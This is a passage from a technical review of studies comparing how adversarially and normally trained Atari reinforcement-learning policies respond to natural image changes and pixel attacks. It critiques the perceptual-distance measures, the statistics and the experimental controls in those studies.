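Both images pass through the same network. At layer $l$, each position $(h,w)$ on a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ has a vector of activations, one per channel. The calculation scales this vector to length 1 to give $y^l_{hw}$, subtracts one image's vector from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a fixed weight in $w_l$, and adds up the squares. It then averages these sums over positions and adds the averages across layers. If a layer had one position and two channels with weights of 1, and the scaled activations changed from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the layer would contribute 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

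Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to test and calibrate such measures. In most trials, a person saw a small colour image patch and two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. In others, a person saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. The distortions included lightness and contrast changes, blur, small shifts, perspective warps and JPEG compression, which closely match the changes Korkmaz applied to Atari screens. But the patches came from photographs, whereas an Atari screen is mostly flat background with a few small objects. Because LPIPS averages over positions, it may assign a small distance to a change that removes the ball from Pong, even though this would matter more to a player than a slight change in the background.

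LPIPS also has no natural cut-off below which a change is invisible. It only ranks pairs of images, and the ranking depends on the choice of network and weights. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether a perceptual measure needs deep features and proposes one based on linear prediction of pixels. It also cites earlier work in which networks that classified images better sometimes gave worse perceptual distances. Vision networks can react strongly to pixel patterns that people hardly notice, so LPIPS might overstate how visible an adversarial change is compared with a natural one. Korkmaz's distances are therefore best read as one reasonable ranking of how visible the changes are.

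### The natural changes

Korkmaz used six kinds of natural change. Brightness and contrast follow the formula above. Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of the $k \times k$ square around it, which removes isolated specks and can also remove small objects. For example, if a ball is two pixels wide and two high on a dark background, a 3 by 3 square centred on any of its pixels contains four bright pixels and five dark ones, so the median is dark and the blur erases the ball.

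Rotation turns the picture about its centre, so pixels near the edge move furthest. On an 84 by 84 frame, a turn of 3 degrees moves a point at the middle of an edge by about 2.2 pixels. A shift moves the whole picture by $t_i$ pixels horizontally and $t_j$ vertically. The perspective transform imitates a view of the screen from a slight angle:

$$\hat{s}(i,j) = s\left( \frac{\Gamma_{11} i + \Gamma_{12} j + \Gamma_{13}}{\Gamma_{31} i + \Gamma_{32} j + \Gamma_{33}},\; \frac{\Gamma_{21} i + \Gamma_{22} j + \Gamma_{23}}{\Gamma_{31} i + \Gamma_{32} j + \Gamma_{33}} \right)$$

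Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a computed position in the old one. The target positions of the four corners determine the matrix $\Gamma$, and the size of the transform is the largest distance any corner moves. Finally, compression artefacts come from the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Dropping detail from the fine patterns leaves faint ripples near edges and visible block boundaries.

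The settings differed from game to game:

| Game | Contrast $\alpha$ | Brightness $\beta$ | Blur, width of square in pixels | Rotation, degrees | Shift $t_i$, $t_j$ in pixels | Perspective, largest corner movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1.2 | 40 | 5 | 1.4 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| JamesBond | 0.9 | 20 | 3 | 1.6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Pong | 1.7 | 40 | 3 | 3 | 2, 1 | 3 |
| Riverraid | 2.4 | -275 | 5 | 1.8 | 1, 2 | 2 |
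| TimePilot | 2.4 | -260 | 5 | 5 | 2, 2 | 3 |

It is hard to accept that all these changes are visually imperceptible, as Korkmaz describes them. In Riverraid, the formula gives $2.4s - 275$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the program clips anything outside that range, every pixel darker than 115 turns black and every pixel brighter than 220 turns white. The average LPIPS distance for this setting was 0.21, against 0.04 for rotation in the same game. A person would be much more likely to overlook the one-pixel shift in JamesBond.

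### How far outside the ball

An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. Changing each of them by one grey level gives a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of

$$\sqrt{7056 \times 1^2} = 84$$

An attacker can move an observation a distance of at most $\sqrt{7056} = 84$ within a perturbation ball of radius one grey level. A brightness shift of ten levels moves it $\sqrt{7056 \times 10^2} = 840$, ten times as far. If the policy receives four stacked frames, both distances double and the ratio stays the same.

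SA-DDQN and RADIAL train at a radius of one level, so their training constrains only the first tenth of the path from the original frame to the brighter one.

Geometric changes leave the ball in another way. Suppose a paddle 10 pixels high is 100 levels brighter than its background, and the picture moves one pixel sideways. The paddle uncovers 10 pixels on one side and covers 10 on the other, so 20 pixels change by 100 levels each. The Euclidean length is about 447, roughly half that of the brightness shift, but the largest single change is 100 times the radius of the ball. Almost any visible movement of a sharp-edged object changes some pixels by much more than the radius, so a limit on each pixel's change excludes small movements however natural they look.

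### Why random changes do so little

Natural changes, like random noise, are chosen without knowledge of the policy, so noise is a useful baseline for how much harm an uninformed change should do. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out this baseline for image classifiers. Their argument also applies to a policy with a finite list of actions, since picking the top-rated action resembles picking the top-rated label.

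Suppose the boundary between two actions is flat near the current frame, and the shortest change that crosses it has length $r$. This shortest change points straight at the boundary. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction points almost entirely sideways, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length goes towards the boundary. A random change must therefore have a length of about

$$r_{\text{random}} \approx \sqrt{d} \; r$$

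For a single Atari frame, $\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{7056} = 84$, so a policy can be very close to changing its action and still tolerate a lot of noise.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can search for the best change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The required length falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}\; r$. If the subspace has one per cent of the full space's dimensions, the best change in it is only about ten times as long as the unrestricted one. The result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. On four image networks, with subspaces from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions, the average measured length was within 10 per cent of the prediction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including noise drawn uniformly from a ball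 of the type used in adversarial training.

The contrast between random and worst-case changes in the Hopper tests also appears in other robots. Zhang and colleagues tested a vanilla policy for Humanoid, a simulated body whose state has 376 dimensions. Its return was 5,271 with no disturbance, 5,648 with random noise in the ball, and 884 under the strongest attack in the same ball. The difference between the first two is well within the spread of the scores. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the three returns were 4,620, 4,480 and 914.

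The connection also runs from noise to attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked how near the closest error must be if a classifier makes mistakes on noisy images. Let each pixel receive independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the classifier err on a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of one image. For a flat boundary, the distance to the nearest error is

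$$D = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $\mu$ of the area to its left. In their example, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values is at a distance of 5.54, more than twenty times as far. Real networks roughly followed the formula. On an Atari frame, noise with a standard deviation of ten levels has the same typical length as a ten-level brightness shift, 840. If such noise changed the action one time in a hundred, the formula would put the nearest harmful change at about 23, or 36 times closer.

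A brightness shift is far from random, because it changes every pixel by the same amount. Whether it does more harm than its length alone would predict depends on $r$, the length of the shortest harmful change. If $r$ is 10, a random change needs a length of about 840 to do harm. A ten-level brightness shift is about that long, so its length would be enough to explain any harm. If $r$ is 40, a random change needs a length of about 3,360, four times that of the ten-level shift. If the shift still did harm, the network would be unusually sensitive to brightness. Korkmaz compares natural and adversarial changes by perceptual distance, which cannot distinguish these two cases.

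### A linear example

A constructed example shows how training could make a policy more resistant to attacks but less resistant to changes in brightness. Let the action gap $G(s)$ be the value of the preferred action minus that of the next-best action. The policy changes its action when the gap falls below zero. Assume the gap depends linearly on the pixels, with gradient $g$, so changing the pixels by $\eta$ changes the gap by $\sum_i g_i \eta_i$.

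An adversary inside the ball moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the gap, so all the contributions add up:

$$\text{largest fall in the ball} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

A brightness shift moves all pixels the same way. Positive and negative contributions then partly cancel:

$$\text{change from brightness} = \beta \sum_i g_i$$

Let the gap be 50, with $\epsilon = 1$ and a shift of ten levels, brighter or darker, whichever lowers the gap.

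| | $\sum_i \lvert g_i\rvert$ | $\big\lvert\sum_i g_i\big\rvert$ | Gap under attack | Gap after brightness shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 1 | 50 - 100 = -50 | 50 - 10 = 40 |
| Policy B | 20 | 15 | 50 - 20 = 30 | 50 - 150 = -100 |

Policy A fails under attack but withstands the brightness shift, and policy B does the reverse. Policy A's weights might add up to 50.5 on the positive side and 49.5 on the negative side. A network that finds edges by comparing neighbouring pixels has weights like these, and brightening the whole screen hardly affects those comparisons. Policy B's weights might add up to 17.5 on the positive side and 2.5 on the negative side, as they would if the network averaged brightness over an area. Averaging limits how much an attacker can change the output through each pixel, but it leaves the policy vulnerable to changes in overall brightness. Korkmaz uses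 Fourier analysis to make a related argument about fine and coarse patterns.

If adversarial training turned policy A into policy B, it would produce the trade-off that Korkmaz reports. But adversarial training does not have to produce this trade-off. The sum of the weights cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values, so a brightness shift lowers the gap by at most $\beta \sum_i |g_i|$. If training reduced the sum of absolute values to 4, the attack would leave a gap of 46, and a ten-level shift would leave a gap of at least 10, whatever the signs of the weights.

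Because the gap is 50 and the radius is 1, a policy resists the attack only if its absolute sum is below 50. It is guaranteed to resist the brightness shift only if the sum is below 5. A policy with a sum between 5 and 50 resists the attack but may not resist the shift. Methods such as SA-DDQN stop penalising a state once the preferred action leads by a set margin throughout the ball, so the penalty does not push the sum below 5. If training shrinks the gap along with the gradient, part of the benefit disappears.

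The example shows only that both outcomes are possible, because real networks are not linear over ten grey levels and one changed action need not lower the score. Ford and colleagues found both outcomes in image classifiers. They took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on a benchmark of natural and noisy image changes. Its average accuracy was 80.9 per cent, against 76.3 for the ordinary network. It did better on speckle noise (81.8 against 62.8) but worse on fog (72.7 against 90.4), contrast (77.0 against 92.2) and brightness (87.1 against 94.0).

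Much of the brightness difference probably reflects the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on ordinary images, since even at the mildest contrast setting it scored 86.7 and the ordinary network 94.7. That lower accuracy can't explain the larger gap at the most severe contrast setting, where the adversarially trained network scored 55.3 and the ordinary network 85.7.

Ford and colleagues also describe an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits that became resistant to attacks but not to noise. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which erases small changes. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2 per cent, against 96.9 for the ordinary network. Because of the rounding, the flat-boundary picture does not hold for this network, and its protection against small changes does not extend to larger ones.

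### Curvature at disturbed frames

The linear picture ignores curvature, which may help to tell adversarial changes from ordinary frames. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, built a detector on this idea. Let $a^*$ be the action that the policy prefers at the observed frame $s$, and let $J(s') = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s')$ be the cost at a nearby frame $s'$, which is low when the policy is confident in that action. The detector takes a small step $\eta$ based on the sign of the gradient and measures how far the cost departs from a straight-line prediction:

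$$\mathcal{L}(s,\eta) = J(s+\eta) - \big[J(s) + \nabla J(s) \cdot \eta\big] \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \eta^{\top} \nabla^2 J(s)\, \eta$$

$$\eta = \varepsilon_0\, \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(s))}{\|\nabla J(s)\|_2}$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ sets the step size, and the matrix $\nabla^2 J$ holds the second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the cost function $J$. The paper leaves out the factor of one half, but this does not affect the test because the detector compares values of $\mathcal{L}$ only with each other. The detector records the mean and standard deviation of $\mathcal{L}$ over an undisturbed run and flags any frame whose value is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean.

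Suppose the cost at a frame is 0.10 and the gradient predicts a cost of 0.15 after the step. If the actual cost after the step is 0.12, $\mathcal{L}$ is -0.03. At an attacked frame with the same prediction, the actual cost might be 0.16, so $\mathcal{L}$ would be +0.01. If $\mathcal{L}$ has a mean of -0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.005 across ordinary frames, the attacked frame is eight standard deviations above that mean.

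We would expect such a difference because an attacker searches near the true frame for a point where the loss for the wrong action is low and the distance from the original is small. At a local minimum of loss plus distance, the sum can't curve downwards in any direction. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen deduce that the loss can curve downwards by no more than the distance term curves upwards. Training optimises the network's weights over many frames without searching around any one of them, so the loss can curve downwards much more strongly at ordinary frames. In their experiments, $\mathcal{L}$ was generally negative at ordinary frames and clearly larger at attacked ones.

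They tested the detector on seven Atari games and six attack methods, with the threshold set to give false alarms on one per cent of ordinary frames. It caught at least 99.4 per cent of frames altered by the one-step gradient attack in every game. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, it caught between 71 and 99 per cent. When they redesigned that attack to evade the detector while keeping at least 90 per cent of its effect on the score, detection fell to between 38 and 85 per cent.

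All of these attacks compute their changes from the policy. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did not test natural changes such as brightness shifts or rotations. Their argument gives no reason to expect a rotated frame to trigger the detector in the same way, because rotation does not involve minimising a cost function. The frame might still trigger the detector because it is unfamiliar. Testing the detector on natural changes would help to settle whether they share a geometry with adversarial changes or only a harmful effect on the score.

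### What "abundance" would require

Korkmaz found that natural changes often did as much damage as the Carlini-Wagner attack, at a smaller perceptual distance and without access to the policy. The distance was smaller in 27 of the 30 combinations of game and natural change. Korkmaz takes this as evidence that high-sensitivity directions are abundant around deep reinforcement learning policies.

It could mean that a typical small change is harmful. The noise results count against this, since random changes in the ball did little to the robot policies while computed changes of the same size ruined them. It could also mean that harmful directions exist almost everywhere an attacker might look. Fawzi and colleagues support this for image classifiers, where even a small random subspace usually contains a fairly short harmful change. Finding that change still requires a search guided by the network,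 so it would not count as natural under Definition 3.2.

Korkmaz's experiments fit best with the claim that many of the changes a policy might meet in practice are harmful. The share of these changes that are harmful matters more to a user than the share of all mathematical directions that are, but six hand-picked families of change can't establish it. The settings also vary by game. If they were chosen after seeing which ones lowered the score, the selection used some knowledge of the policies, and harmful cases would be overrepresented.

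A stronger test would draw settings at random from a range of natural changes fixed in advance. It would measure how many of them reduce the return by a stated amount at each perceptual distance, with random noise at the same distance as a control. Korkmaz's results show only that several simple changes, made without computing anything from the policy, can severely reduce its score. Many of these changes did so for vanilla policies as well as adversarially trained ones, so finding that harmful changes are common would not by itself show that adversarial training makes policies more vulnerable to them.

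## The Atari comparison of adversarially and normally trained policies

In the 2023 study, Korkmaz applied the same natural changes to normally trained (vanilla) and adversarially trained (SA-DDQN and RADIAL) policies to test whether adversarial training makes policies more vulnerable to such changes. At fixed strengths, the changes ruined nearly all of the policies, so the results could not be used to rank them. The claim that vanilla policies are more robust comes from further tests that varied the strength of each change.

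### The policies and the ten runs

The vanilla policies used double Q-learning, which corrects a bias in the ordinary DQN target. That target uses the highest estimated value at the next state, which is often too high. If two actions are both worth 1.0 and the network estimates them at 0.8 and 1.2, the target uses 1.2. Double Q-learning picks the action with one network and takes its value from another, whose errors are partly different. The vanilla, SA-DDQN and RADIAL policies all used prioritised experience replay, which revisits a recorded move more often if the network's prediction for it was far off. The main difference is therefore nominally the robustness term in the loss.

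Korkmaz reports means and standard errors from "10 independent runs". A run could mean training a new network or playing another game with the same one. An earlier workshop version, *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), describes averaging over 10 episodes (single games).

The published scores also point to ten games. Points in BankHeist come in tens. When the picture was rotated, the vanilla policy averaged 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.264. Suppose two of ten games ended on 10 points and eight on 0. The mean is then 2, the standard deviation is 4, and the standard error is

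$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 1.265$$

Under the perspective transform, the policy averaged 1.0 with an error of 0.948, which is consistent with scoring 10 points in one game and 0 in nine others. Ten separately trained networks playing one game each would give the same figures, but the workshop paper's wording makes one network playing ten games more likely.

In that case the standard errors measure how much the score varies from game to game, not how much it would vary if someone trained the network again. Retraining can change the score a great deal. Korkmaz does not list clean scores, but they can be calculated from the impact formula. In BankHeist, compression left the vanilla policy with 17 points and an impact of 0.980. With a minimum score of zero, the clean score was about 17 / 0.02 = 850. The vanilla DQN of Zhang and colleagues scored 1,308 in the same game. A comparison of training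 methods needs several networks per method, because otherwise an apparent difference between methods could be a difference between two particular networks.

### Natural changes compared with an attack

The tests on vanilla policies compared six natural changes with the Carlini-Wagner attack across five games. The table gives the impact of each change, with its average perceptual distance (LPIPS) in brackets.

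| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.982 (0.066) | 0.451 (0.262) | 0.995 (0.613) | 0.928 (0.271) | 0.567 (0.134) |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 (0.031) | 0.913 (0.011) | 1.000 (0.219) | 0.951 (0.215) | 0.663 (0.105) |
| Blur | 0.979 (0.167) | 0.635 (0.071) | 1.000 (0.035) | 0.946 (0.144) | 0.589 (0.201) |
| Rotation | 0.997 (0.052) | 0.635 (0.028) | 0.990 (0.102) | 0.942 (0.042) | 0.581 (0.102) |
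| Shift | 0.985 (0.049) | 0.865 (0.065) | 1.000 (0.246) | 0.935 (0.095) | 0.623 (0.117) |
| Compression | 0.980 (0.024) | 0.884 (0.133) | 0.962 (0.251) | 0.803 (0.225) | 0.578 (0.159) |
| Perspective | 0.998 (0.040) | 0.865 (0.012) | 0.996 (0.014) | 0.968 (0.042) | 0.624 (0.044) |

The natural change had a higher impact than the attack in 24 of the 30 combinations of game and natural change. Where the attack did more harm, the difference was usually tiny. The main exception was Riverraid, where compression had an impact of 0.803 and the attack 0.928. The natural change had the larger perceptual distance in only three combinations: blur in BankHeist, and blur and compression in TimePilot.

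The most striking result is in JamesBond, where the figures imply a clean score of about 520. The attack reduced the score to 285 at a distance of 0.262, while the brightness and contrast change reduced it to 45 at a distance of 0.011, about 24 times smaller. This setting raises a black pixel from 0 to 20 and leaves a pixel at 200 unchanged, so dark areas become slightly lighter and bright objects stay almost the same. A perspective transform that moved the corners by at most one pixel reduced the score to 75 at a distance of 0.012.

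The uncertainty in JamesBond is smaller than it looks. Korkmaz gives the attack's impact as 0.451 ± 0.231 and describes all such ± figures as standard errors, but many of those for impacts appear to be standard deviations, which are about three times larger when there are ten games. For compression in Pong, for example, the raw score has a standard error of 0.428 points. The impact scale covers 42 points, so the standard error on that scale should be 0.010, but the paper's table gives 0.032. The raw scores in JamesBond, 285 ± 25 under the attack and 45 ± 7 under brightness and contrast changes, leave little doubt that the brightness and contrast changes harmed this policy more.

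Ten games of TimePilot are too few to rank the changes. The average score was 4,090 ± 348 points under the attack and 3,180 ± 711 under the brightness and contrast change, the most harmful natural change by impact. The difference of 910 points has a standard error of about 790. All six natural changes have a higher impact than the attack in this game, but none of the differences is reliable on its own.

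A few entries also seem to be wrong. The other TimePilot results imply a clean score of about 9,440. The raw score of 3,150 printed for rotation would then give an impact of 0.67, but the paper gives 0.581. A raw score of 3,950 would fit, so one digit is probably a misprint. Rotation also has the same perceptual distance and error in Pong and TimePilot (0.1020 ± 0.0115), although the images and angles differ, so one pair of figures may have been copied from the other. These errors do not change the overall pattern.

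A larger problem is the choice of attack. The Carlini-Wagner method minimises pixel distance while changing the action at each frame. It does not minimise the score or LPIPS. In Pong it produced the largest perceptual distance in the table, yet Zhang and colleagues reduced a vanilla DQN's score to -21 by changing each pixel by at most one grey level. An attack designed around LPIPS could reproduce any natural change, so the strongest attack at a given perceptual distance must do at least as much harm as any natural change at that distance. The results show that simple natural changes can match one widely used attack, but not that they can match the worst case.

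### The same changes on adversarially trained policies

Korkmaz then applied the natural changes to SA-DDQN and RADIAL policies in BankHeist and Pong, using the same settings as before. The table lists the impacts.

| Change | BankHeist, vanilla | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, vanilla | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
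| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The vanilla figures for BankHeist are up to 0.005 higher than those in the five-game comparison, although the settings are the same. The paper does not explain this, but the difference is too small to matter.

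Of the 36 impacts, 32 are above 0.95, and differences within this range have little practical meaning. The vanilla policy's largest advantage is 0.038, for compression in Pong. All three policies lost almost every point there, with the vanilla policy scoring about -19.4 and both adversarially trained policies scoring -21.

The four impacts below 0.95 all belong to adversarially trained policies. The largest difference by far is for blur in BankHeist, where SA-DDQN lost 0.3 per cent of its score and the vanilla policy lost 98 per cent. Blur was also the most visible of the BankHeist changes. Its perceptual distance from the original was 0.167, about three times that of the 1.4-degree rotation that reduced SA-DDQN's score to the minimum. In Pong, the impacts for blur correspond to scores of about -13 for SA-DDQN, -17 for RADIAL and -21 for the vanilla policy, so SA-DDQN and RADIAL did better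 than the vanilla policy but still lost heavily.

SA-DDQN and RADIAL also differ sharply. RADIAL lost 98.5 per cent of its BankHeist score under the blur that hardly affected SA-DDQN, although both methods train against changes of up to one grey level per pixel. Training against changes of that size therefore does not generally make a policy resistant to blur. SA-DDQN's resistance could come from its particular penalty, or from features that one network happened to learn.

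This table could hardly have shown a large advantage for vanilla training. Korkmaz kept the settings of the five-game comparison and notes that they were not optimised to affect adversarially trained policies. At those settings, the vanilla policies had already lost at least 96 per cent of what they could lose in BankHeist and Pong. An adversarially trained policy could do much better, as SA-DDQN did under blur, but not much worse. Testing which policy tolerates stronger changes would require starting with weaker ones and gradually increasing their strength.

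### The brightness result

The next tests did this for brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Korkmaz concludes that vanilla policies were more robust over a wide range of strengths, and gives numbers in the text for brightness. Brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20 had a negligible impact on the vanilla policy but an impact close to 1, meaning almost complete failure, on the adversarially trained policy. This is the study's strongest evidence that adversarial training can do harm.

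These numbers are almost certainly grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding 3.1 would push every pixel far beyond white, and the vanilla policy could not have kept playing as well as before. The weakest shift is therefore about 1.2 per cent of the full scale and the strongest about 8 per cent. A person comparing two screens would struggle to see the weakest shift and might notice the strongest, but could play equally well with either.

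Neither the text nor the caption names the games or says which adversarial method the plots show. SA-DDQN is the more likely method, because the 2021 workshop paper reports tests of the same four changes and used only SA-DDQN. Attack results from another group help to narrow down the game. Oikarinen and colleagues tested SA-DDQN with PGD attacks at radii well beyond the one it trained on:

| Game | SA-DDQN, clean | Attack of up to 3 grey levels | Attack of up to 5 grey levels |
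|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,238 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | -19.8 |
| RoadRunner | 45,870 | 20,170 | 3,350 |

An attacker who may alter each pixel by up to 5 levels can shift them all by 3.1, so if that uniform shift makes a policy collapse, a good 5-level attack should too. SA-DDQN kept 91 per cent of its score in BankHeist under a 5-level attack, and slightly more in Freeway. PGD may have missed the most damaging change, but a total collapse from brightness would still be surprising in those games. A collapse is much more plausible in Pong, where SA-DDQN played perfectly under 3-level attacks but lost almost every point under 5-level attacks. RADIAL scored 21 in Pong even at 5 levels, which again suggests that the collapsing policy was SA-DDQN. RoadRunner is also possible, since SA-DDQN's score there fell by more than half at 3 levels.

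If the game was Pong, and the policy behaved like the one that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, the brightness result says something specific about the network. In the earlier linear example, the damage from an attack depended on $\sum_i |g_i|$, and the damage from a brightness shift on $|\sum_i g_i|$. SA-DDQN withstood an attack of 3 levels but failed under a shift of 3.1. If $G$ is the gap at the original frame, then

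$$3 \sum_i |g_i| \;<\; G \;<\; 3.1\, \Big|\sum_i g_i\Big|$$

so the plain sum must be at least 97 per cent of the sum of absolute values. Nearly all the weights would have the same sign, and uniform brightness would be close to the worst direction an attacker could choose. For the vanilla policy, an attack of one level was enough to change its actions and a shift of 20 levels was not, so the plain sum is less than a twentieth of the sum of absolute values. This is the contrast between policies B and A in the earlier example, in a more extreme form.

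Real networks are not linear, and 97 per cent is high enough to cast doubt on the assumptions. A simpler mechanism could produce such a sharp collapse. Most of a Pong screen is one flat background colour. If the network treated any pixel a few levels above that colour as part of an object, noise below the threshold would have no effect, but a slightly larger uniform shift would make it treat the whole background as an object at once. The handwritten-digit network that learned to round its pixels did something similar. Alternatively, the policy or its image processing may have differed from the one that Oikarinen and colleagues used. Running a brightness test on the released SA-DDQN policy and recording its action values at each step would distinguish between these explanations.

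The vanilla policy's tolerance also has limits. In BankHeist, a brightness increase of 40 combined with a contrast factor of 1.2 cut its score by 97 per cent, as did a rotation of only 1.4 degrees. In Pong, it failed under a rotation of 3 degrees. If the plots cover these games, the vanilla policy has an advantage only under milder changes. For some users these milder changes matter most, since a camera is more likely to drift by 10 grey levels than by 100.

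Korkmaz explains the results by the frequency of image patterns. In this account, adversarial changes consist mostly of fine detail, and training against them may leave a policy vulnerable to coarse changes such as brightness. SA-DDQN's result under blur in BankHeist fits this explanation, because blur removes fine detail, but RADIAL's failure under the same blur does not.

### Other differences between the policies

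The comparison supports a claim about adversarial training only if the policies were otherwise alike. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reports attacks on the publicly released SA-DDQN and RADIAL policies and notes that both use a single frame as input instead of the usual stack of four. Korkmaz does not say whether the tested policies were the released ones or how many frames the vanilla policies received.

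This could matter for brightness in particular. A policy with four frames can detect motion by subtracting one frame from the next, which cancels any uniform shift in brightness. If the background goes from 87 to 97 in every frame, the difference between frames is still zero. A policy with one frame can't do this and depends more on the actual pixel values, although it can still compare neighbouring pixels, so it need not be sensitive to brightness. If the vanilla policies had four frames and the others had one, part of the brightness result could come from the input format.

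Training length is another possible difference. Zhang and colleagues trained their vanilla DQN and SA-DDQN for 6 million frames to save time, whereas most DQN papers use 20 million. They also had to lower the learning rate for BankHeist because training did not reliably converge within 6 million steps. Korkmaz does not report training lengths. The implied vanilla score of 850 in BankHeist suggests that Korkmaz did not use Zhang and colleagues' vanilla policy, so the adversarially and normally trained policies may have come from different training set-ups.

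The network's design may differ as well. The 2023 paper cites double Q-learning for the vanilla policies, while the workshop version cites a paper on the "dueling" architecture, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such choices can have large effects. Their vanilla policy trained with A3C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly, scored a perfect 21 in Pong under PGD attacks of 1 and 3 grey levels, where the vanilla DQN scored -21. They attribute this partly to max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest signal in each small area, and partly to the greater randomness of A3C training. The choice of algorithm and architecture can therefore increase a vanilla policy's apparent robustness as much as adversarial training can.

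A3C was less resistant than it looked. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated a pessimistic score of -21 for it at 1/255, compared with 21 for SA-DDQN and RADIAL. The brightness tests have no corresponding gap between a weak test and a strong one, because a shift of a given size can change each frame in only one way. Brightness results are therefore easier to reproduce than attack results, if the paper identifies the policy and the game.

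If SA-DDQN's clean score in BankHeist was close to the 1,238 that Oikarinen and colleagues measured, it scored about 147 points after the brightness and contrast change, against 17 for the vanilla policy. The impacts, 0.881 for SA-DDQN and 0.971 for the vanilla policy, make the two results look more alike than these scores do. A difference in clean scores cannot explain the result for the brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20, because an impact near 0 means that a policy kept nearly all of its score and an impact near 1 means that it lost nearly all of it. Raw scores would still show whether the vanilla policy played well without the shifts.

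The range of games and methods is also narrow. Zhang et al. and Oikarinen et al. both used four games: BankHeist, Freeway, Pong and RoadRunner. The fixed-strength comparison covers only BankHeist and Pong. Oikarinen et al. suspect that earlier work chose the four games because they are easy for Q-learning. The published comparison leaves out ATLA, WocaR and RARL. Korkmaz mentions that a full version of the paper has further results for policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, but the published version does not report them.

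A better controlled experiment would train several networks per method on the same number of frames, with the same architecture and input format. It would then increase each change from zero until every policy failed, recording the strength at which each lost half its score. In Pong, a vanilla network might lose half its score at a brightness shift of 30 levels and an SA-DDQN network at 3. If five networks of each kind gave similar figures, chance in training would be an unlikely explanation. Repeating the test with SA-DDQN at radii of 0, 1 and 3 levels would show whether tolerance of brightness changes falls steadily as protection against attacks increases.

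### How far the conclusions go

Korkmaz's most careful conclusion from these results is that robustness to bounded pixel changes "can come at the cost" of robustness to natural ones. The brightness result supports this for at least one adversarially trained policy, subject to the reservations about input format and training. The paper goes too far when it also concludes that work on robust policies has been misdirected from a security point of view because the resulting policies are less robust than vanilla ones. A vanilla DQN that loses every point in Pong to an attack of one grey level is a poor choice wherever someone might carry out such an attack, however well it copes with a brighter screen.

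Korkmaz's web page for the paper goes further, listing as a highlight that standard reinforcement learning is robust to imperceptible natural perturbations. The five-game comparison contradicts this. Under natural changes that the paper calls visually imperceptible, the vanilla policies lost between 58 and 100 per cent of what they could lose. They did better only in the tests of varying strength, where some of the changes were weaker.

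The 2021 workshop paper also predicted that adversarially trained policies would have difficulty in the harder Procgen games, where generalisation is essential. A second workshop version from the same year says only that they might. The brightness results are not enough to support this prediction, since a new level can change the game's layout as well as its backgrounds and colours. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL on Procgen, so their results, discussed later, bear directly on it.

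### The 2024 workshop paper and the lack of replications

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe* (Korkmaz, 2024) makes the broadest claim in this line of work, setting out to refute what it describes as a consensus that adversarial training makes policies robust and safe. It contains no new experiments and describes itself as a summary of results from four earlier papers. Its plots of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression have the same caption as those in the 2023 study, so it should not count as a second confirmation of the brightness result.

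Korkmaz's 2022 work on attacks that transfer between policies provides a separate kind of evidence. The attacker computes a perturbation from a vanilla policy and applies it to an SA-DDQN policy it has no access to. In a harder version, the vanilla policy also comes from a different game. The table shows the impact on SA-DDQN, with Gaussian noise for comparison.

| Game | Gaussian noise | Computed from a vanilla policy | Computed from a vanilla policy for another game |
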